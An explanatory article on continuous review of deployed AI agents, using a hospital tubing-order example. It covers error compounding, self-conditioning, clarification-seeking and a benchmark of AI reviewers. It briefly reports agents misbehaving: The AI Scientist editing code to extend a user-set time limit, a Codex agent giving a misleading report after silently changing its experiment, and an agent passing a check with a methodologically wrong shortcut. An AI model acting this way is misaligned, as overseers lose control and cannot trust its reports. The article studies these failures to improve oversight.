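# Continuous review of AI agents: catching misread tasks, outdated sources and unworkable advice

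## What is continuous assessment of an AI agent, and what is it meant to prevent?

Continuous assessment of an AI agent is review of its work that continues for as long as people use the agent, happens both on a schedule and in response to events, and can change what the agent does next. Agents need this review because, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, they look things up, decide on steps, edit files or place orders, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows before anyone checks. The review is meant to catch honest mistakes. An agent that conceals what it is doing is a different problem with its own literature.

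The vocabulary of this field is unsettled. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They concluded that best practices, validated methods and even common terms for monitoring AI after release are still at an early stage. Other sources therefore use different words for several of the concepts defined below.

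### Agents, runs and traces

An agent is an AI system that receives a goal from a person, plans steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as web search, files or an ordering system. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives much the same definition. It uses "agentic AI" to mean several coordinated agents that divide up a job and work on it for long periods with little human supervision.

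Such an agent is built around a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it. On its own the model can only write, so the software around it, which engineers call the harness, supplies it with information, passes its instructions to the tools and brings back the results. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic cycle that the agent repeats. The model receives a view of the current state of the task, retrieves what it needs, decides on an action, carries it out through a tool, observes the result and updates its plan.

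*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes two translations in this process. The model turns a person's goal into a plan, and the tools turn the plan into actions. Either translation can lose part of what the person wanted, and Passi and Singh call the distance between what the person asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". They also point out that people who use an agent hand over discretion as well as labour, because the agent decides how to do the job and may choose a method nobody has approved.

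Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent for purchasing. The agent reads requests that wards type into a form, checks price and product lists, and then either recommends a purchase to a human buyer or, for small sums, places the order itself. One morning a nurse writes "replace the pumps' tubing". The pumps are infusion pumps, which push fluids and drugs into a patient's vein at a controlled rate, and the tubing is a disposable part. The agent plans to find out which tubing the ward uses, check that a supplier still sells it, compare prices and order a month's supply. It opens the product list, queries two suppliers, picks one and sends the order.

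Everything from the nurse's request to the order confirmation is one run, which is a single execution of a task by an agent, from instruction to result. The record of the run is its trace, which OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines as the end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. Zhou and colleagues also want the log to show what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, and to link each action to whatever led to it. The trace of the tubing order would contain the nurse's message, the product list the agent opened, the prices it got back and the order itself.

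Traces grow long quickly. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a 7,230-word log.

A trace also doesn't prove that its final statement is true. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript (its word for the trace) from the outcome. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The hospital would need to check more than whether its tubing order exists, because the order could still be wrong.

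### The three errors

A misread task is a run in which the agent pursues something other than what the person asked for or needed. The purchasing agent misreads its task if it takes "replace the pumps' tubing" as an order for pumps. Even if it does every later step well, such as finding a reputable manufacturer and a good price, the ward will still receive pumps it did not want.

With an outdated source, the agent understands the request but relies on information that was once correct and is now out of date. Here it works from an old product list and orders tubing that the manufacturer has withdrawn. This error differs from language models' better-known habit of making facts up, because the list was accurate when it was written. Checking the order against the list won't reveal the error, since the two agree.

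Work is operationally wrong when it passes the stated checks but would fail or do harm in the setting where people will use it. Suppose the hospital's specification gives a length, a bore, a connector type and sterile packaging. The agent finds a current product that meets all four requirements and costs less than the usual one, but it doesn't fit the ward's pumps. The specification didn't name the pump model because whoever wrote it assumed every buyer would know.

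These errors are not always easy to tell apart. Tubing that doesn't fit could also be called a misreading, since the ward needed tubing for its own pumps. The distinction is still useful because the hospital has to fix each error differently. If the agent misread the request, someone has to correct its understanding. If the source was outdated, the hospital needs a new list. If the order was operationally wrong, the agent followed the written requirements, and another run with the same requirements could easily produce the same error. A single order can also have more than one fault. For example, the tubing might not fit because the list was old.

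None of these errors makes the software crash, so the order goes through. The stock system records a delivery, the finance office books the expense, and the agent's next run uses the order as a template for a repeat. "Unsupervised automated momentum" describes this condition, in which work keeps advancing, and people and systems keep building on it, although nobody has checked that it is still right. The phrase is not an established technical term. The word "error" alone doesn't convey how a mistake becomes entrenched. Nobody at the hospital ever decided that the tubing was right, but after a few weeks the choice looks settled because so much else depends on it.

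### How it differs from testing, sign-off and uptime checks

The hospital will presumably have tested the agent before using it, by giving it sample requests and comparing its orders with the correct ones. Rao and colleagues consider such tests valuable but limited. Most take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use, and the same agent can respond differently to the same input. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. A single correct result in a test is therefore weak evidence that the agent will get a later order right.

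Tests can also go out of date. If the hospital built its sample answers in March and the manufacturer withdrew the tubing in June, an agent that orders the old product will still pass. Anthropic notes a similar difficulty with research agents, where the correct answer shifts as the reference material changes. According to the law firm summary *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, by Rahmat Lim & Partners, Singapore's government framework for agents recommends tests before deployment and then a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring, because organisations cannot anticipate every risk.

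A single approval at the start is not enough either. A human buyer may find the agent's plan sensible and click "approve", but the approval covers only that version of the plan, and agents revise their plans as they go. If the usual supplier has run out and the agent substitutes another product, nobody has approved the substitute. Passi and Singh place most emphasis on what a person needs in order to intervene usefully: knowledge of what the system tends to get wrong, a view of what it has done, and enough control to redirect it. Without these, they argue, an approval prompt or a pause button provides little more than the appearance of supervision. A buyer who sees only "Order tubing for Ward 6?" cannot tell that the product list is out of date.

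Continuous assessment covers more than whether the system is running. Rao and colleagues separate functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended, from operational monitoring, which checks whether it maintains consistent service across its infrastructure. The purchasing agent could always be available and respond within seconds while ordering withdrawn tubing for every ward. Despite its name, operational monitoring would not catch this operational mistake, because it covers servers and response times, not whether the tubing fits.

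Functionality monitoring comes much closer to continuous assessment, but Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement, so a hospital that collected error figures and did nothing with them would still be monitoring. One participant in their workshops complained that it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly. By definition, continuous assessment requires that a finding be able to stop a run, send it back, correct the list or cancel the order.

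Continuous assessment means reviewing an agent's work repeatedly, without someone watching every step. Passi and Singh observe that an agent loses much of its practical value if its users have to review everything it does. Some reviews follow a cadence, a schedule set in time, steps or number of runs. Others follow a trigger, an event that calls for a review outside the schedule, such as a manufacturer's notice that it has withdrawn a product. The reviewer may be a person or an AI reviewer, a language model that reads an agent's trace or output and flags problems.

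### Before action, during a run, after it

Passi and Singh divide oversight into steering before the agent starts, real-time monitoring while it works and post-hoc auditing after it finishes. Zhou and colleagues list approval before an action, review after it, and escalation triggers, which let an agent work alone until a sign of risk, such as an irreversible step, makes it stop and ask. The two schemes differ slightly because approval can happen during a run, such as just before the agent sends an order, whereas steering ends before the run begins. It is simplest to classify oversight by how much the agent has already done when it takes place.

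Before the agent acts, the reviewer has the instruction, the limits on what the agent may do, and the plan. A plan that begins "obtain quotes for eight infusion pumps" immediately shows that the agent has misread the task, and the reviewer can correct it in one sentence. Other mistakes are not yet visible because the agent has not opened any product list. The hospital could try to prevent them by writing everything into the instruction, down to the pump model and the edition of the product list. According to Passi and Singh, an agent given too little guidance fills the gaps with its own assumptions, while a user who gives too much has done most of the thinking that the agent was supposed to take over.

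During a run, a reviewer examines the work at checkpoints before it continues. At that point the reviewer can see from the trace which list the agent consulted, and the order has not yet gone out. An agent produces material faster than a person can read it, so the reviewer needs a few signs to look for. Passi and Singh watched a biologist use one while his team was testing agents on classifying the leg movements of fruit flies. He plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs over a couple of seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one curve should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something went wrong at an earlier step. For the tubing order, the equivalent signs would be the date on the product list and the pump model that the tubing fits.

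After a run, the reviewer has the whole trace and the finished result, and only trying the tubing on a pump would reveal more. But by then the order may have shipped, and the reviewer may be tempted to check only the result. In the same laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. It used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the figures fell within tolerance and the agent passed. The team discovered that the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong" only when they reconstructed the agent's steps.

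Checking the steps the hospital's agent took is compatible with Anthropic's advice, although the two seem to conflict. Anthropic says testers often do better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, since agents find valid routes that nobody anticipated. But it is objecting to tests that require a fixed sequence of tool calls, and in the same guide it tells teams to read transcripts regularly. Which supplier the agent queried first doesn't matter to the hospital, but whether it checked the pump model does, even in a month when the tubing happens to fit, because an agent that skips the check can order the same tubing again after the ward has changed its pumps.

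## Why does an agent's mistake grow when nobody checks?

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes will probably make one in a long enough run, and it may then base the rest of its work on that mistake. The effect of length on the chance of a mistake is simple to calculate, but measuring how much an uncorrected mistake harms later steps requires experiments.

### The compounding calculation

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 and a run has 100 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

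Now suppose a reviewer checks the work after every 20 steps. A block of 20 steps has no errors with probability 0.99²⁰, about 0.818, so roughly 18.2% of blocks contain an error. If the reviewer finds and fully repairs 80% of the faulty blocks, 3.6% of blocks stay faulty. The chance that all five blocks end up free of errors is then 0.964⁵, or about 83%. If the reviewer catches only half of the faulty blocks, the chance is 62%.

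*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the same formula to find how long a task an agent can complete. If p is the accuracy per step, the success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent with 99% per-step accuracy therefore has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing 693.

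These figures assume that accuracy stays constant, steps are independent, the agent never corrects itself and the reviewer's repairs are complete. Under those assumptions, review helps, but early review has no advantage. A reviewer who examined the same five blocks with the same skill after step 100 would also reach 83%. Reviewing during the run is better only if an error makes later work worse or harder to repair, and the calculation includes neither effect.

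Errors at different steps aren't independent, partly because some tasks are much harder than others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, includes results for an agent built on GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average success rate of 99% per step could likewise combine easy runs at 99.9% with hard ones at 98.1%. If half the runs were of each kind and each run had 100 steps, 53% of all runs would finish without error, but only 15% of the hard ones would.

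Assuming that a repair is complete is also optimistic. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) gave agents the same task again after they had repaired a mistake in it. When the agents had simply retried until they succeeded, the repair held the second time in 52.4% of cases and through the third in 42.9%. Agents that also kept a lesson from the repair did better, at 76.9% and 67.3%. A successful retry may correct this month's tubing order without removing the cause of the mistake, which could then recur next month.

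### Earlier errors make further errors likelier

A language model produces its output from the text it is given, called its context, and an agent's context usually includes a record of its own earlier steps. If that record contains many errors, the model may continue the pattern by making more.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns when it answered without writing out its working.

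The decline in accuracy might have come only from the growing length of the context. To test whether earlier errors also contributed, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them worse.

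Reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, did not show this effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards succeeding at the task more than continuing the text. It may also be because the software removes their old working from the context, so they approach each turn afresh.

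Later work casts doubt on how far that result extends. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with failed attempts in the context. The models' new solutions stayed noticeably closer to the failed reasoning, and explicitly labelling the draft as wrong generally did not prevent this. The effect was weaker in frontier models than in small ones, but still present. The running-sum models needed only the latest total from their history, whereas a failed draft contains a wrong approach to the same problem. An agent revising its own purchasing plan is closer to the situation of the models given failed drafts.

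*Pigeonholing* (2026) also found that wrong earlier turns can cause models to make mistakes on problems where they were initially confident. GPT-4.1's accuracy on a spatial reasoning problem when the conversation contained no earlier errors hardly predicted its accuracy after two wrong turns (rank correlation 0.13). The correlation was 0.52 for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its ability carried over better, though far from completely.

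Evidence from realistic agent tasks is rougher. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks and looked for agents that repeatedly made the same mistakes or built on earlier ones. They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. They warn that judging whether a step in these tasks was correct is subjective.

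Removing old errors from the context helped in the running-sum task, where models did better the fewer past turns they saw. But *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) notes that clearing the context also discards the diagnosis of what went wrong. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from invented histories with no environment behind them. The hospital's mistaken order, however, exists at the supplier as well as in the agent's log. If someone deletes it only from the log, the agent may place a second order while the first is still on its way.

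### Early assumptions persist

When an agent misreads a task, it has often guessed at details missing from the request. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues studied what happens when those details arrive later. They split fully specified instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, a simulated user first asked how long Jay would need to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later revealed that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60 and loses two every 15 minutes to melting.

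Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39% when the instruction was split across several messages instead of given complete. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept about 95% of their original performance, so the splitting had lost little information. Performance fell because the models answered too early. They guessed the missing details, proposed a full solution and then relied too heavily on it as more details arrived. Their best attempts were only 16% worse than with the complete instruction, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

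Restating the request helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 out of 100 with the original instruction and 59.1 when the details arrived piece by piece. A final message that repeated every detail raised the average to 76.6. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when the same details came in a single opening message, so the earlier turns still lowered its score even after it had all the details. A nurse who replies "I meant the tubing, not the pumps" may face the same problem if the agent has already built a plan around pumps.

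The cause is in dispute. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models are capable enough and that the failure comes from a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. Their method for closing this gap significantly reduced the loss. The cause matters a good deal to whoever designs the agent, but the hospital's immediate problem is the same either way, since a wrong reading can survive later messages that contradict it.

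Laban and colleagues simulated the conversations, with another language model playing the user, and tested systems from 2025 or earlier. They think their figures probably understate the problem, because every simulated user eventually supplied all the necessary information, which real users often don't do.

### Damage carried in the document

Errors saved in a file remain even when a new conversation clears the old context. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured such damage with 19 models and real documents from 52 professional fields. They used pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into files by expense category, then merge them back into one ledger in date order. Each edit was a separate session, so the model had no memory of its earlier work and saw only the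 resulting files. The researchers counted any difference from the original after the second edit as damage.

After 20 edits, the three strongest models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had degraded the documents by about 25% on average, and the average across all 19 models was 50%. The damage kept growing with more edits, though more slowly, and by 100 edits GPT-5.4 had preserved less than 60% of the original. The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models kept essentially intact.

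About 80% of the loss came from sudden drops, in which a single round trip lost at least ten percentage points. In other rounds, the models returned the document nearly unchanged, so someone who checked two or three edits could easily find nothing wrong and stop checking. With GPT-5.4, 13.9% of runs had at least one such drop within two edits, and 55.2% had one within 20. If every pair of edits had carried the same independent 13.9% risk, about 78% of runs would have had a drop within 20 edits. The drops therefore seem to concentrate in particular documents or edits, much as METR's failures concentrate in particular tasks.

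The stronger models also did damage that was harder to notice. Weak models mainly deleted content, whereas frontier models mainly kept it but introduced errors. A buyer is more likely to notice a missing row in a product list than a wrong connector size.

In this test, four models scored about six points lower on average with file and code tools than without them, although the researchers had built only a basic harness and say that a better one might give better results. Scores in short trials were a poor predictor of scores in longer ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly tied after two edits, at 91.5 and 91.1, but scored 48.3 and 64.1 after 20.

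### Spread beyond the agent

Other people and systems receive the agent's output without the steps that led to it. Passi and Singh note that agents can act across many connected systems at once, so a small mistake can spread quickly. When several agents share a job, one may pass incomplete information to another or fail to ask for what it needs. The receiving agent can then do its part correctly and still produce a wrong result.

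The hospital's tubing order shows why a mistake takes more work to fix the later it is caught. Before the agent sends the order, a reviewer only has to change a product number. Once the supplier has shipped the tubing, someone must arrange a return and find replacement stock. After the tubing reaches the wards, staff have to find every box and any repeat orders based on the first.

How quickly a mistake becomes harder to correct depends on what follows it. An unused draft is almost as easy to correct after a month as after an hour. An order that automatically starts deliveries and payments becomes harder to undo with each one, and harm to a patient may be impossible to repair.

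### Do better models correct themselves?

Better models do recover from some of their own errors, a possibility the compounding calculation excludes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined agents that had recovered from one error and then made another. They recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall, from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type as the earlier one, and from 47.5% when it was of a different type. A single unresolved error may still prevent the agent from completing the task.

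Models are also improving quickly overall. In the document experiment, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which Laban and colleagues place 16 months apart. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, so its score doesn't show how the newest systems perform.

Telling a model to check itself is less dependable than training a better one. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running total at every turn. Some Gemma models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

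The bigger difficulty is that the agent gets no sign that it has made the hospital's three errors. A badly formed query returns an error message, so the agent can try again, but a mistaken order for pumps returns an order confirmation. A more capable model might think to ask which pump the ward uses, which would prevent some of these errors. But it cannot correct a mistake using evidence it never receives, and in these cases the nurse, the manufacturer or the ward often has that evidence.

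### Longer time horizons and longer unchecked work

METR measures progress by the length of task an agent can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. It fits a curve to an agent's results on more than a hundred software tasks and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50% or 80%. A 50% time horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

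These horizons have grown quickly, but the recent values are uncertain. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It published an update on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand, from The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

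The tasks behind the horizons are also tidier than most work. METR describes them as self-contained and well specified, with success that a program can check, and says that agents do worse on messier tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that METR acknowledges that very few of its tasks punish mistakes. The November update added more open-ended work, where the results were weaker. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them to be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that on real work inside OpenAI, the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. The hospital's orders depend on facts about wards and pumps that may not be in the request,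 so a horizon measured on clean software tasks probably overstates what the agent placing those orders can do.

Even taken at face value, a 50% horizon is a low standard for deciding whether to buy an agent. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones. As a rough estimate, the constant-error formula implies that an agent with an even chance of completing a 40-hour task would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

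If steps stay the same size, the formula implies that an agent with a horizon ten times as long makes about a tenth as many errors per step. But people will reasonably give such an agent longer jobs, and Passi and Singh warn that people may also grow complacent about a system that is usually right. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step while the run grows from 100 steps to 1,000, the chance of a run without errors is still about 37%. In the runs that do go wrong, the average number of steps after the first error rises from about 58 to about 580. Unless someone reviews the work along the way, any of those steps may build on the error.

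## How does review catch an agent that has misread its task?

Review catches a misread task by comparing the agent's work with what the person originally asked for. This takes the least effort before the agent has acted, but it must also continue during the run, because an agent that understands the task at first can lose track of it later.

### Four ways to misread a task

A misreading can enter at either step of Passi and Singh's goal-plan-execution gap: between goal and plan, or between plan and execution.

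Some requests have more than one reasonable meaning, and the agent picks one without telling anyone as it turns the goal into a plan. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle vague instructions, includes a request to "organize" a list. A GPT-5 agent asked whether this meant sorting, and if so in which order. CodeLlama-70B, an older model, wrote code that sorted the items by ID number in ascending order. The purchasing agent also chooses a meaning without asking when it takes "replace the pumps' tubing" as an order for pumps.

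Other requests are clear but incomplete, and the agent fills the gap with an assumption. The nurse didn't say how much tubing the ward needed, so the agent planned for a month's supply. She may have wanted one set per pump that afternoon. An agent can make such an assumption while planning, or during the run when an order form requires a quantity.

An agent can also drop a constraint between plan and execution. Suppose the nurse had added "by Friday". The usual supplier has no stock, so the agent switches to another, which won't deliver until Tuesday. Passi and Singh describe a similar failure in The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When experiments exceeded the time limit set by users, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster.

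Finally, an agent can replace the goal with a narrower or wider one. The agent that measured a single fruit fly instead of the whole group had narrowed its task. The purchasing agent would widen its task if it responded to one request for tubing by setting up a monthly standing order. A reviewer who reads the plan will see the standing order if the agent included it from the start, but will miss it if the agent adds it only when the supplier's website offers one.

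### Agents seldom ask

Agents rarely ask for clarification when they are unsure what a request means. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. In the sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back afterwards by correcting the work, rejecting it or reporting that it had failed.

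These figures don't mean that the agent misread half of its tasks, because a failure report may concern an ordinary bug and some users changed their minds. A language model also did the classifying, and the developers, who had all chosen to publish their logs, may not be typical. But the agent did misread some tasks outright. When Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, they found that one of the most common failures was work entirely unrelated to the request.

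The developers did much of the review themselves, and they could do it early because the median turn lasted about 20 seconds. A purchasing agent that works through ward requests with no nurse watching doesn't get these corrections.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps agents to ask questions when a task description is incomplete. The researchers took 500 real software problems with complete descriptions and had GPT-4o write shorter versions that left out much of the detail. Agents attempted the problems with the full description, with the short one, and with the short one plus instructions to question a simulated user who knew the full text. Every model solved significantly more problems when it had to ask questions than when it had the short description alone, in the best case 74% more. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance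 it achieved with the full description, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Most of the models were poor at judging when to ask. In a second experiment, agents received either the full or the short description and could choose whether to ask the user questions. Guessing at random would have been right half the time. When told only that it could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 74% of the time, but it asked nothing for 44% of the short descriptions. When told that questions were critical to success, it was right 89% of the time and missed only 18% of the short descriptions. With the same instructions, Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything, and Llama 3.1 70B asked questions for 93% of the full descriptions.

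The models that asked better questions looked things up first. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about things it couldn't learn from the code. Qwen 3 Coder, when required to ask, used about six questions to get a similar amount of information. The purchasing agent should likewise look up which pumps Ward 6 has before it asks the nurse anything. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues caution that real users may be less cooperative than their simulated user.

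Later methods try to make asking less haphazard. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent rate from 0 to 1 how much a request leaves open, and requires it to ask whenever the rating reaches a set threshold. A rating of 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they didn't state, so the agent would be guessing. Edwards and Schuster's *Ask or Assume* (2026) also relies on the model to decide whether to ask. According to *CONTRA* (2026), methods of this kind often miss necessary questions. CONTRA's method first looks broadly for possible questions, then discards the redundant or irrelevant ones. In its developers' own tests, it scored best of four methods with all four agents, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

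None of this helps much when the agent is confidently wrong. An agent that sees only one meaning in "replace the pumps' tubing" has no reason to rate the request as unclear, so someone else has to notice the misreading.

### Reviewing the tubing order step by step

Suppose the nurse's request reads "replace the pumps' tubing by Friday". The agent first writes down its understanding of the goal and its assumptions. It should describe the intended result in its own words, because repeating "replace the pumps' tubing" wouldn't show how it understood the phrase. If it wrote "Ward 6 will receive eight new infusion pumps", the misreading would be obvious. A sound version would be "Ward 6 will receive tubing for its existing pumps by Friday", followed by the assumption that the ward wants a month's supply.

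The reviewer then compares this statement with the nurse's own message and anything she has added since. Later checks should use her words too, not the agent's summary of them. If the summary mentions new pumps, an order for pumps will match it even if she never asked for them. Passi and Singh also warn against relying on a model's account of its own steps, which is often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

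In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's report that was misleading but not obviously false. They added a review procedure to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran each of five research tasks once with it and once without. The agent carried out the reviews itself, following set questions and inspecting the underlying records. One task was to compare a new search method with a saved baseline on 24 problems. When the usual way of running the experiment failed, the agent switched to a fallback that generated random numbers differently from the baseline.

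Without the review, the agent mentioned the fallback but reported the same configuration and random seed, and didn't notice that the comparison had changed. With the review, it compared the fallback's code with the baseline's, restored the original procedure and ran the experiment again. The new method beat the baseline both times, so knowing only which method won would not have revealed the problem.

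The reviewer checks the plan before any step that costs money or is hard to undo, so it checks the tubing plan before the agent sends the order. In another of Sun and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to choose the best setting for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. One setting was 70% accurate and found every positive case. The other was 80% accurate but found only a third of them. The plan left out whether accuracy or finding positive cases mattered more. Without the review, the agent chose accuracy and explained its assumption afterwards. With the review, it asked first. The user chose accuracy too, but a hospital screening for a serious disease could easily have preferred the other setting.

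During the run, the reviewer needs a list of the agent's consequential choices, with the evidence for each. Sun and colleagues write each entry as three short sentences that state what the agent decided, what follows from that decision, and what the user should confirm. For the tubing, an entry might read: "The agent switched to a second supplier. This moves delivery from Thursday to Tuesday. The nurse should confirm whether the ward can wait." The agent would attach the first supplier's stock notice and the second supplier's delivery date.

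The list must be short enough for someone to read. Sun and colleagues prioritize choices that break an explicit constraint, change the meaning of the task, risk substantial rework or would probably change the user's mind. The list should include the new delivery date but not the order in which the agent queried suppliers.

When the run ends, the reviewer compares the result with the request again. The order confirmation should show tubing for Ward 6, in the quantity the nurse confirmed, with delivery by Friday. The reviewer can also find at this stage that the agent has answered a narrower question than the one it received. Sun and colleagues asked Codex which of two methods for training a model performed better. Without the review, Codex ran one method once, tried 167 combinations of settings for the other, and recommended the one it had tuned. The setting it found was good, but that method's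 advantage could have come from the extra tuning. With the review, Codex still recommended that setting but told the user about the unequal tuning.

### How well AI reviewers identify the decision

Five tasks, each run once with and once without the procedure, can't show how reliably such a review works. To measure part of that reliability, Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, a set of 300 software cases for testing AI reviewers, split into three subsets of 100 that cover different kinds of misreading.

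SpecGAP tests whether a reviewer can find missing requirements. Sun and colleagues took software projects with detailed requirement documents and deleted 484 requirements, usually four or five per project. They checked that the remaining text was coherent and didn't reveal what they had removed. They left the code unchanged, so it still followed the deleted requirements. The reviewer had to find behaviour that the code implemented but the document no longer specified. In one example, the document omitted how to score unanswered questions, a choice that could reverse a ranking.

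SilentSwap covers code that departs from a requirement still in the document. It leaves the document complete and makes five substitutions in each project's code. For instance, a program that should accept only exact matches might accept answers with a similar meaning. The project's existing tests had to keep passing. Sun and colleagues also wrote a separate test for each substitution, which passed on the original code and failed on the changed code. To rule out interference between substitutions, they confirmed that each test passed when only the other four were present.

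FeedbackTrace comes from real sessions in SWE-chat. Each case ends just before a user objected to something the agent had done, and the reviewer had to name the decision that the user should have had a chance to confirm. In one example, the agent planned a cleanup that could delete data the user wanted to keep. Sun and colleagues wrote the reference answer from the user's later objection, which they hid from the reviewer. They kept only sessions in which they found no other decision that the user should have had a chance to confirm. Two human reviewers agreed on 92% to 94% of the reference answers across the three subsets.

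Eight models acted as reviewers, first with the original material and then with evidence organised by a program that Sun and colleagues call the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. For a trace, the program groups the user's requests, the agent's actions and its replies by task. For code, it groups each result with the conditions and operations that produce it, and links related parts. Every item keeps a reference to its source. The program uses no language model, and the AI reviewer still makes the judgment.

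The table gives one main score per subset, from 0 to 1, first with the original material and then with organised evidence. Each score is the average of grades from two other language models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max.

| AI reviewer | Missing requirements found (SpecGAP) | Changed behaviour explained (SilentSwap) | Decision to verify named (FeedbackTrace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.268 → 0.288 | 0.460 → 0.485 |
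| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.583 → 0.603 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.223 → 0.268 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.125 → 0.155 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.135 → 0.160 | 0.258 → 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.690 → 0.730 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.678 → 0.710 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

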